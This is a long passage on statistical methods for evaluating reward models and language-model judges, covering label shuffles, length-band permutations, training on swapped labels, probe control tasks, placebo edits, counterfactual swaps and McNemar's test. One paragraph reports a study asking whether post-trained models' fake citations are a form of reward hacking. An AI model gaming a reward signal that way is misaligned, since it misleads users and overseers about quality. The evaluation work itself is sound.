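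Some datasets record whether response A or response B won. Permuting that column keeps A's total number of wins the same, which matters if the order of the responses was not random. If A won 80% of the pairs and a judge picks A 80% of the time, the judge's expected accuracy after the permutation is 68%, which is the chance agreement that Cohen's kappa subtracts. Replacing the labels with coin tosses would instead give an expected accuracy of 50%.

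When several pairs come from one comparison, it is better to shuffle the ratings among the responses and rebuild the pairs than to flip a coin for each pair. Four different slider ratings yield six pairs, and six separate coin tosses produce a contradictory ranking (such as A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) 62.5% of the time. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) proposes a similar shuffle for scores used in training. Permuting the scores among responses to the same prompt preserves their average, spread and ties, whereas replacing them with random numbers does not.

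### P-values from shuffles

If m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that score at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. If one shuffle matches or beats the real score, the p-value is 2/101, or 0.0198.

The simpler formula b/m, where b is the number of the m shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, can give a p-value of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this is wrong. If the labels have no relation to the model's picks, the real labels are just one more random arrangement, so their score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores and ranks first with probability 1/(m + 1). With 20 shuffles, an evaluator who rejects when b/m is at most 0.05 will reject when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2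 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

The error grows with the number of tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, where b/m would be exactly zero for about 30 genes even if none had any effect. An evaluator who tests one reward model for 20 features has a smaller version of this problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. Even the correct formula can't give a p-value that low with 100 shuffles, and needs at least 399.

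### Why every fixed model averages 50%

Setting each test label by a coin toss gives every fixed model an expected accuracy of 50%, because the toss matches the model's choice half the time. The same is true of a rule that always picks the longer response.

The length rule that scored 59.81% on Chatbot Arena votes would beat practically every shuffle and get the lowest possible p-value. That result would correctly rule out the hypothesis that its picks are unrelated to people's choices, since they are related through length. Shuffling the training labels does not isolate the effect of length either, because it breaks the link between length and preference along with every other link. A reward model that had learned only to prefer long responses would still beat models trained on random labels.

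### Shuffling within groups

A shuffle can test whether a model does more than follow length only if it keeps the link between length and preference. The evaluator relabels each pair "longer" or "shorter", according to which response the annotator chose, then groups pairs with similar length gaps and permutes the labels within each group. The longer response still wins the same number of pairs in each group, but the shuffle randomizes which pairs those are.

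Suppose that in every band people prefer the longer response 65% of the time and the model picks it 80% of the time. After the shuffle, the model's expected accuracy is

0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.52 + 0.07 = 59%.

If the model's accuracy on the original labels is 70%, it is 20 points above chance but only 11 points above the 59% baseline. If its accuracy is 59%, there is no evidence that it can tell the pairs where people preferred the longer response from the pairs where they didn't. Replacing the labels in each band with coin tosses instead of shuffling them would defeat the purpose, because the expected accuracy would return to 50%.

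The length bands have to be narrow. Suppose that half of the pairs have small length gaps, and that in these pairs people prefer the longer response 55% of the time and the model picks it 60% of the time. In the other half, with large gaps, the rates are 75% and 100%. The overall rates are then 65% and 80%. If the labels are shuffled within a single wide band, the model's expected agreement with them is 59%. If they are shuffled within separate bands, it is 51% for small gaps and 75% for large ones, or 63% on average. The wide band therefore makes the baseline four points too low, because it leaves out agreement that the model could get from length alone.

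*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) ran into this problem when matching pairs on a feature. The study trained a simple preference model that favoured the output of post-trained language models, which tend to cite more, over that of their untuned versions. Limiting the comparison to pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one did not remove the preference, because a difference of one citation was enough to produce it. When the counts were equal, the two outputs tied in 856 of 904 pairs. The model still favoured the post-trained output in 38 of the other 48, so a preference may remain, but it affects few pairs.

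Statisticians call a shuffle within groups a restricted permutation, and call the grouping feature a confounder. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) explains that the shuffle destroys the direct link between labels and inputs but preserves the link through the confounder. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) measures how much the model learned from the confounder by retraining it after each shuffle and averaging the scores.

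*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) argues that shuffling within a group leaves many labels correct when one label dominates the group. If the longer response won 90% of the pairs in a group, about 82% of the labels stay the same after shuffling (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The average score across shuffles can then rise above chance even if the confounder has no effect on the inputs.

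The same thing can happen with preference models. If people prefer the longer response in 65% of pairs, a model that ignores length and identifies the preferred response 70% of the time will pick the longer one 56% of the time, simply because it is often right. Its expected accuracy after the shuffle is 52%. The 59% in the earlier example therefore measures how strongly the model's picks are associated with length, but it does not show that adding words to a response would raise its score.

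### What each grouping preserves

The same method works for other features, but the evaluator has to choose a label that expresses the habit to be preserved.

| Group | Label to permute | What the shuffle preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Length band | Longer or shorter response won | How often the longer response wins at that length gap |
| Source pair | Which of the two sources won | Each source's win rate against the other |
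| Annotator | First or second response won | How often that annotator chooses the first response |

If model A beats model B in 75% of their pairs, a reward model that always picks A scores 75% before and after a shuffle within that source pair, because its accuracy comes entirely from the source. Shuffling an annotator's labels also differs from shuffling the ratings in the history that a personalised model reads, because the latter changes the model's input.

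An evaluator can preserve several features at once by shuffling labels within each combination of their values. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* gives the example of combining three age groups and two genders into six groups. In preference data, the groups quickly become small. The median PRISM annotator has 19 comparisons, so splitting these into four length bands leaves about five in each, and a group with only one pair cannot be shuffled.

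The p-value is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis, every arrangement the shuffle can produce is as likely as the observed one. Shuffling within wide length bands violates this condition because the longer response wins more often at the top of the band than at the bottom. Shuffling an annotator's labels across sessions also violates it if the annotator chose carefully in the first session but clicked on the first response in the second session.

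Repeated judgements are another common problem. Suppose ten people judge each of 100 pairs and always agree. Only 100 of the 1,000 labels are independent. Tossing a coin for each label would give a 95% margin of about 3 points around 50%, while tossing one coin per pair gives the correct margin of about 10 points. In Community Alignment, where at least ten people answered some of the same prompts, tossing a coin for each label could make an unremarkable accuracy look significant.

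Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested a seizure-detection classifier on recordings of brain activity from 23 patients, each of whom had segments with and without a seizure. Zare shuffled the labels within each patient, which preserved each patient's share of seizure segments, and refitted the classifier after each of 100 shuffles. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random seizure segment above a random segment without one, was 0.793 with the real labels. After shuffling, it averaged 0.502, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

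In a second task, the classifier had to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. All of a person's segments had the same label, so shuffling within a person would have changed nothing. Zare instead shuffled the diagnoses among the 65 participants and gave each person's new diagnosis to all of their segments. The real score was 0.836. The shuffled scores averaged 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.073 despite the 13,170 segments.

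Both tasks had a p-value of 0.0099, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles. Yet the real score was 29 standard deviations above the shuffled average for seizures and fewer than five for Alzheimer's, so the average and spread of the shuffled scores should be reported with the p-value. The p-value also does not show that a model beats simpler ones. On seizures, a classifier using hand-designed features scored 0.739, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models' scores included zero.

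### Training on swapped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured what happens to reward models as their training labels become more random. In a separate experiment that motivated this one, 50 people failed to notice 91% of the times the experimenter secretly swapped the response they had chosen. Wu then swapped the labels of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's HH data, trained new reward models, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters, five training runs per condition) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three runs per condition).

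DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. The average reward margin shrank much sooner, halving at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

| Training labels swapped | Drop in DeBERTa's accuracy | Comparisons in which McNemar's test detected the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |
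| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

The Bradley–Terry model explains why accuracy falls less than the margin. If people prefer a response with probability p and the experimenter swaps a share s of the labels, that response wins in the training data with probability (1 − s)p + s(1 − p). For any s below 50%, the preferred response still wins more often than not, so the correct ranking does not change and a model with unlimited data would keep its accuracy. Its margins would still shrink. With p = 80% and s = 30%, the probability falls to 62% and the margin falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

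Smaller margins are thus the right response to noisier labels and do not by themselves show that a model ranks responses worse. Changes in which response it prefers are better evidence. With 10% of labels swapped, the model's preference differed from that of the model trained on clean labels on 11.3% of pairs, although accuracy fell by less than a point. The two models differed on 20.4% of pairs with 30% of labels swapped and on 43.7% with 50% swapped. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation, since two training runs on clean labels would also disagree on some pairs.

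The effect also depended on which labels were swapped. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, 40% of DeBERTa's verdicts changed, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage if the errors are concentrated on pairs with small margins.

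Wu next used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Wu used 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on clean labels. Selection by a model trained on clean labels raised this score by 0.335, while selection by a model trained with 50% of labels swapped barely raised it. Because a reward model did the scoring, the experiment measures agreement with clean training rather than with people.

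Every reward model, including the ones trained on pure noise, gave higher scores to the responses it picked as N increased. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. The highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 32, so a rising reward during best-of-N selection is no evidence that the responses are improving.

Standard tests detected the swapped labels. McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs that only one model ranks correctly with the number that only the other does, found a difference in 64% of comparisons at 10% corruption and in all of them from 20% upwards. The 25 comparisons behind each percentage reuse the same five clean and five corrupted training runs, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 25 independent comparisons. Wu also applied a permutation test from *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling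 Assumptions* (2020), which checks whether two sets of pairwise choices come from the same probabilities. With all five runs per condition, this test detected every level of corruption. Both tests need a model trained on clean labels for comparison, which a developer with corrupted data may not have.

### A model trained on noise is not a random scorer

With half of the labels swapped, the training data contained no information about preferences, and accuracy was at chance. The scores still correlated with response length (Spearman correlation of 0.39). Random scores for the 17,104 test responses would have had a correlation within about 0.02 of zero.

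Wu contrasts the 0.39 with a correlation of 0.16 for the clean model, but the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line rather than how similar the rankings are. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped and fell back to 0.15 with 50%. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though the scores clearly depend on length at 50%. This is probably because a pretrained language model already represents the length of a text, and its scores can vary with length even if the labels are unrelated to length.

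The accuracy of these models was near 50% partly because length only weakly predicts preference in the HH data. On other datasets, the same kind of model could score well above or below 50%. If people prefer the longer response in 65% of pairs, a noise-trained model that happens to pick the longer response 80% of the time scores 59%, and one that picks the shorter response 80% of the time scores 41%. Neither model has learned anything from the labels, yet with 1,000 test pairs both scores are far outside the range expected from guessing.

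*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results for a reward model trained from Llama-3.1-8B on the preference dataset HelpSteer2 with entirely random labels. The model scored 53.2% on the benchmark RewardBench and 45.2% on the benchmark RM-Bench. The paper concludes that the model learned essentially nothing, which is right as far as the labels are concerned. But if each benchmark has thousands of independent pairs, differences of 3 and 5 points from 50% are larger than guessing would usually produce. The model may have favoured some feature that is more common among the right answers in RewardBench and among the wrong answers in RM-Bench.

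In the same study, *Beyond Binary Preferences*, "50% corruption" means replacing half of the labels with random ones, which are often correct. With two possible labels, this amounts to swapping about 25% of them. Because of this difference in terms, the study appears to contradict Wu when it reports that its model still scored 75.7% on RewardBench at 50% corruption, against 84.3% with clean labels.

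To establish a null baseline, an evaluator needs to retrain several models with different label shuffles and random seeds, and should report the average and spread of their accuracy. An average consistently away from 50% suggests that the starting model already had a preference that correlates with the test labels, or that information about the test set leaked into training.

Researchers who train chatbots directly on preference pairs also use randomly labelled pairs, to separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of extra training. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) has a control that picks two candidate responses at random and randomly labels one as preferred, with the same prompts and training settings as the full method. This changes the responses in the pairs as well as their labels. Keeping the original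 pairs and randomising only the labels would isolate the effect of the preferences.

### The case against permutation baselines

Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, argue that a model trained on permuted labels is the wrong uninformed baseline, because it still sees the inputs at test time and might arrive at a good rule. They recommend a constant predictor, which gives the same probabilities for every input. They prove that, for suitable loss functions, a model can beat the best constant predictor only if the inputs carry information about the labels.

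In their counterexample, the single input and its label are both 1 in two-thirds of cases and both −1 in the rest. A simple learning algorithm matches the most common label to the most common input. Permuting the labels leaves two-thirds of them at 1, so the algorithm finds the correct rule as easily from permuted data as from real data. The "uninformed" baseline is then perfect, so no model can beat it.

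Labeling preference pairs by coin toss avoids this failure because each response is equally likely to be the winner, so the label frequencies no longer reveal the rule. A shuffle within length bands deliberately keeps the frequencies, to test what a model can score from them. For preference pairs in random order, the best constant predictor gives each response a 50% chance, so the recommended baseline is chance level.

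Gressmann and colleagues concede in a footnote that a permutation baseline that scores too well does limited harm, because it makes real improvements harder to detect but does not create false ones. A baseline that scores too low can create false improvements. The noise-trained model scored 45.2% on RM-Bench, so a model that guessed would appear to have gained almost 5 points. The safest practice is to use 50% as the chance level for accuracy and to treat retraining on shuffled labels as a check on the training procedure.

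### Control tasks

Random labels can also be used to measure how much a model can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed this idea for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal representations. If a probe can identify nouns and verbs, the language model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have memorised which words are nouns.

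For their control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the language model.

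Unlike coin tosses, the random labels here follow a rule that holds in both the training and test data, so memorisation improves test accuracy. A comparable control for a personalised preference model would give each annotator a random but fixed taste, such as a preference for longer or shorter responses. High accuracy on new pairs from the same annotators would show that the model can memorise individual tastes, though not that it had done so on the real data.

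Control tasks have drawn two main criticisms. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they are unlike natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it is always one or the other, so context is useless and memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when the study replaced the language model with one that had random weights. A high control score can therefore reflect how easily words can be identified from the representations, as well as how well the probe memorises.

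More recent studies shuffle the real labels within groups, which avoids inventing an artificial rule. In *From Seeds to Semantics*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an image generator's initial random noise to predict what the final image would show. When they shuffled the labels within groups of images that a classifier had labelled with similar confidence and retrained the probes, accuracy on new images was 10.03%, where chance was 10%.

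*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a language model would succeed at a task from its internal state at some point in its reasoning. Success rates varied with the position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The study shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate, and retrained the probes. AUROC was on average 0.284 higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones for probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes had therefore learned more about success than position alone could tell them, much as a reward model that clearly beats the 59% baseline has learned more than length.

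## Swapping one feature and testing whether judgements changed

In a counterfactual swap, the evaluator changes one feature of the input, keeps the trained model and the rest of the input fixed, and checks whether the model's judgements change. This directly tests whether adding words to a response would raise its score, whereas shuffling labels can show only that the model's picks are associated with length.

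### The swap procedure

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights, instructions and settings stay the same throughout.
2. Score both responses in every test pair, and record the margin and the preferred response.
3. Change one feature, such as the annotator's ID, the label that names a response's source, or the length of a response.
4. Score the pairs again.
5. For each pair, record the change in margin, whether the preferred response changed (a flip), and whether the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

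A large change in margin does not always flip the judgement. A fall from 3 to 1 leaves it the same, but a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses it. A model with many margins near zero therefore has a higher flip rate than one with larger margins, even if the swap shifts both models' scores by the same amount.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use the word "flip" differently in *DynaCF*. Their training method edits superficial features of the chosen response, such as its formatting, and gives less weight to pairs whose margins are sensitive to these edits. It counts a flip whenever the margin is negative after the edit, even if it was already negative. For a model that ranks 30% of pairs wrongly, an edit with no effect would produce a "flip rate" of 30%. A dependence test should count only pairs whose verdict changed.

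Liu and colleagues also edit only the chosen response, which they list as a limitation. If a model scores any edited text slightly lower, editing chosen responses can only turn correct judgements into wrong ones, and editing rejected responses can only do the reverse. An evaluator can avoid this problem by editing the chosen response in a random half of the pairs and the rejected response in the other half.

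### Placebo edits

Almost any change to a text will flip a few verdicts. A placebo edit is a change of the same kind and size as the swap, but it leaves the tested feature unchanged, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The flip rate after placebo edits is the baseline for the flip rate after the swap.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 language models on short decision cases, such as whether to approve a loan or interview a job candidate. They measured a baseline with 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of decisions flipped. Changing a person's name or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, and no more than 4.7% in any of the ten fields they studied. Without the baseline, these flips would look like evidence of bias. Changing the prestige of a source, for example from a leading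 bank's analyst to an investor's blog, flipped 5.8% of decisions on average, barely above the baseline, but 22.6% in finance.

If 15 of the 300 control pairs flipped, the 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from about 3% to 8%. Evaluators should also measure the baseline separately for each model, because models differ in how often they flip. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on only 1.3% of all the swaps, so its own baseline is probably well below 5%, and a 4% effect on that model could be real. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the same light damage to punctuation and capital letters changed 0.7% of one judge's verdicts and 4.3% of another's.

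For each case, Basu and Chakraborty also made 20 random word substitutions of the same length as the swap and in the same part of the text. They calculated the share of cases in which the real swap flipped the decision and at least some of the substitutions did not, and treated a share above 55% as evidence of a systematic effect. But only cases in which the swap flipped the decision count towards this share, so it cannot exceed the flip rate, which was far below 55% in every field. A better measure from the same data is to score each case 1 if the swap flipped the decision and 0 if not, subtract the share of the 20 substitutions that flipped it, and average the results across cases. An average above zero means that the swap flips more decisions than random edits do.

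Tests of source labels also need placebo labels as a control. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had language models choose between two summaries with irrelevant labels. Under two of the three prompting methods, the labels shifted the choices noticeably towards one side. Researchers who tested only labels that name a source could mistake this general effect of labelling for a preference between sources.

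### When a rewrite changes more than one feature

An evaluator can replace an annotator's ID without changing anything else, but changing the tone of a response means rewriting it, and the language model that rewrites it may also fix its typos. Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting each response twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing either with the original, so that side effects common to both cancel out.

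The researchers tested the method on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change the score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When a language model rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. Across the dataset, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

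The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that these add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the feature. If the rewriter fixed typos only when making a review more positive, the side effects would not cancel. Evaluators should also check the edits themselves. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models rate each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changed the target feature and preserved the rest, and compared these ratings with those for untargeted random edits.

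### Response order and repeated runs

Evaluators have to run a pairwise judge on each pair in both orders, before and after swapping the feature, which takes four runs per pair. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of the verdicts of a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of those of stronger judges from MiniMax. Averaging a response's margin over the two orders removes a constant preference for one position. If the judge gives only verdicts, the evaluator can treat a pair as a tie when reversing the order changes the verdict.

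Some judges also sample their output, so they can give different verdicts on identical input. If a judge prefers response A with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 90%. If a swap lowers p to 80%, the verdicts before and after the swap disagree 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), but only 8 points of that come from the swap. The evaluator therefore has to run the unchanged pairs at least twice and compare the flip rate between those runs with the flip rate after the swap.

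Repeated runs can also be used to check the statistical analysis. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had 40 versions and configurations of language models answer every question twice. The true difference between two runs of the same model is zero, so a valid 95% interval should exclude zero about 5% of the time. On one set of questions, it did so in 2 of the 40 cases. If significant differences appear in much more than 5% of cases, the analysis is underestimating the noise.

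Averaging several runs per pair makes a test more sensitive. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a comparison of two models on 198 questions can reliably detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. When a judge gives its verdict in the first word of its output, the evaluator can instead read the probability of each verdict, which removes the sampling noise without repeated runs.

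Another option is to set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the judge always chooses its most probable answer. Ryu and colleagues did this with the judges they ran themselves, so that any change in a verdict would come from the edited text. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model under study. At temperature zero, a shift in probability from 51% to 49% reverses the verdict, while a shift from 95% to 55% leaves it unchanged. The setting is appropriate if developers will also use the judge at temperature zero.

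### McNemar's test

To test whether a swap changed a model's accuracy, the evaluator counts how many pairs the model ranked correctly before and after. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 pairs falls from 70% to 67%:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| **Wrong before** | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| **Total** | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

The 910 pairs on which correctness stayed the same have no bearing on whether accuracy rose or fell. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the other 90. If the swap has no effect on expected accuracy, a pair that changes is equally likely to go either way, so about 45 should go from right to wrong. With b pairs going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is

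(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10.

Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.002. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the bootstrap and the sign test give nearly the same result. The sign test gives the probability that 90 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 30.

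An unpaired test would treat the 70% and the 67% as coming from two separate sets of 1,000 pairs. The 3-point difference would then have a standard error of 2.1 points and a p-value of about 0.15. The paired standard error is only 0.9 points, because the model's verdict was the same both times on most pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points.

The chi-squared approximation is poor when few pairs change. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact binomial test when fewer than 25 pairs change, and the chi-squared test with a continuity correction otherwise. With 8 changes in one direction and 2 in the other, the exact p-value is 0.11.

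McNemar's test can also compare two separately trained models, as Wu did to test for swapped training labels. In a swap test, both sets of judgements come from the same frozen model.

### Why accuracy can fall without the feature being useful

A significant drop in accuracy does not show that the model was using the feature to make better judgements, because any edit that makes a model erratic pulls its accuracy towards 50%. Suppose a model is right on 700 pairs and wrong on 300, and an edit flips a random 5% of its verdicts. On average, 35 right verdicts become wrong and 15 wrong ones become right. McNemar's statistic is then (35 − 15)² / 50 = 8, with a p-value of 0.005, even though the flips had nothing to do with the feature.

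The worked example has the same weakness. Flipping 90 verdicts at random would on average turn 63 from right to wrong and 27 from wrong to right, close to the observed 60 and 30. The drop in accuracy is real, but it may come from general instability. To find out, the evaluator should use McNemar's test to compare the model's accuracy after the swap with its accuracy after a placebo edit of the same size.

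### Why many judgements can flip without a change in accuracy

Now suppose that 45 pairs go from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. Accuracy is 70% before and after, McNemar's statistic is zero and the p-value is 1. The swap still reversed 90 judgements, or 9% of the total, which matters to people whose responses lost because of it, even though other people's responses won.

Comparing the flips with those from a placebo edit can reveal this kind of instability. The evaluator applies each edit separately to every pair and counts the pairs whose judgement flips under only one edit. If the swap flips 90 pairs and the placebo flips 50, with 30 flipped by both, then 60 pairs flip only after the swap and 20 only after the placebo. McNemar's test now gives (60 − 20)² / 80 = 20, with a p-value below 0.0001. The swap causes more flips than an irrelevant edit, although accuracy has not changed.

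The flips may also favour the response that received the feature. Suppose the evaluator adds the feature to one randomly chosen response in each pair, and 80 of the 90 flips go towards that response and 10 away from it. A sign test on these counts gives an extremely low p-value, even if exactly half of the flips are towards the response people preferred. Accuracy stays the same because the randomly added feature is unrelated to the labels.

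Ryu and colleagues used this kind of test to measure how typos and informal spelling affect language-model judges. Each judge read a response about two people and decided whether it took a position against one of them (biased) or was neutral. With a realistic amount of noise, verdicts changed from neutral to biased up to 120 times as often as from biased to neutral. The starting verdicts cannot explain this imbalance, because the judges had called 50% to 57% of the clean responses neutral, which left about as many verdicts that could change in either direction. The result does not show which of the clean verdicts were right, because the flip rate measures only how stable a judge's verdicts are.

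When a judge can declare ties, the evaluator has to decide in advance whether a change from a win to a tie counts as a flip. If ties get half credit, the score on a pair can also change by half a point, which the paired permutation test can handle but McNemar's test cannot.

### Testing changes in margin

Margins contain more information than verdicts because they show changes too small to flip a verdict. In a paired permutation test, the evaluator subtracts each pair's margin before the swap from its margin after. If the swap has no effect, the labels "before" and "after" are interchangeable, so each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The evaluator randomly reverses the signs many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models (Chandrahas, 2026), tries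 every combination of signs when there are 12 or fewer items and a random sample otherwise.

For example, suppose the margins of six pairs change by −0.8, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and +0.1. The sum is −2.1. Of the 64 possible combinations of signs, four give a sum at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 4/64, or 0.06. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test works the same way but replaces the sizes of the changes with their ranks, from 1 for the smallest to 6 for the largest, so a single extreme change has less influence on the result. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) uses McNemar's test for right and wrong answers and the signed-rank test for a judge's scores.

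Both tests can miss changes in opposite directions because they cancel out in the average. To detect them, the evaluator can compare the absolute change in each pair's margin after the swap with the absolute change after a placebo edit.

| Question | What to compare | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Did accuracy change? | Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right pairs | McNemar's test, exact if few pairs changed |
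| Did verdicts move towards the feature? | Flips towards and away from the response with the feature | Sign test |
| Did the swap flip more verdicts than an irrelevant edit? | Pairs flipped only by the swap and only by the placebo | McNemar's test on flips |
| Did margins rise or fall? | Each pair's margin before and after | Paired permutation or signed-rank test |
| Did margins change more than after an irrelevant edit? | Absolute changes after the swap and after the placebo | Paired permutation test |

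### Significance when the model is deterministic

Many preference models always give the same text the same score, so rerunning one on the same pairs would produce the same flips. A significance test on such a model accounts for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of pairs. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and the p-value concerns that population.

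Wang illustrates this with two deterministic models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Neither would change its answers if asked again, but each model's score would typically vary by about 5 with a different set of 100 questions. The difference of 2 is no evidence that the second model is better in general.

If a deterministic model reverses its judgement when only the annotator's name changes, that single flip is enough to show, without a statistical test, that the model is sensitive to the name on that pair. Tests are necessary for broader claims, such as that the swap lowers accuracy or causes more flips than a placebo across pairs of the same kind. These claims apply only to the population from which the pairs came. If the evaluator selected pairs with unusually small margins, the flip rate is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary pairs.

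### Pairs from the same annotator or prompt

The tests so far assume that pairs are independent. In preference data, one annotator often supplies many pairs, and a swap may affect them all in a similar way. Suppose 50 annotators supply 20 pairs each, and the effects of the swap on two pairs from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average then increases by a factor of

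1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9.

The 1,000 pairs carry only as much information as about 345 independent ones (1,000 / 2.9). In the McNemar example, the statistic falls from 10 to 3.4 and the p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.06, so even a weak correlation makes the result non-significant.

An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can calculate the standard error directly from the data. For each pair, let d be the change in correctness: −1 for right to wrong, +1 for wrong to right and 0 otherwise. Miller's formula is equivalent to subtracting the overall average from every d, adding up the results for each annotator, squaring each annotator's total, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by the number of pairs. Positive correlation makes the annotators' totals larger, which raises the standard error. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading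 test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

A cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any measure, including the flip rate:

1. Draw 50 annotators at random from the original 50, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the pairs of each annotator drawn, as many times as that annotator appears.
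3. Compute the flip rate or the change in accuracy.
4. Repeat, for example 10,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Kaplan applied this method to questions that each had six paraphrases. He resampled whole questions with all their paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent tests. A paired permutation test needs a similar adjustment, in which the evaluator reverses the signs of all of an annotator's differences together.

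Grouping by annotator is not enough when several people judge the same prompts, as in part of Community Alignment, because pairs may be correlated through a shared prompt as well as a shared annotator. A linear mixed model can include an effect for annotator and an effect for prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the simple paired test is a special case of such a model, and that the clustered test is too under certain conditions.

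### Training seeds

A swap test on one trained model does not show whether the training method produces the same dependence every time, because random choices in training, such as the order of the data, can lead to different models. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained a personalised language model twice with the same random seed, and its accuracy still changed from 74.5% to 73.5% because the computation was not fully repeatable.

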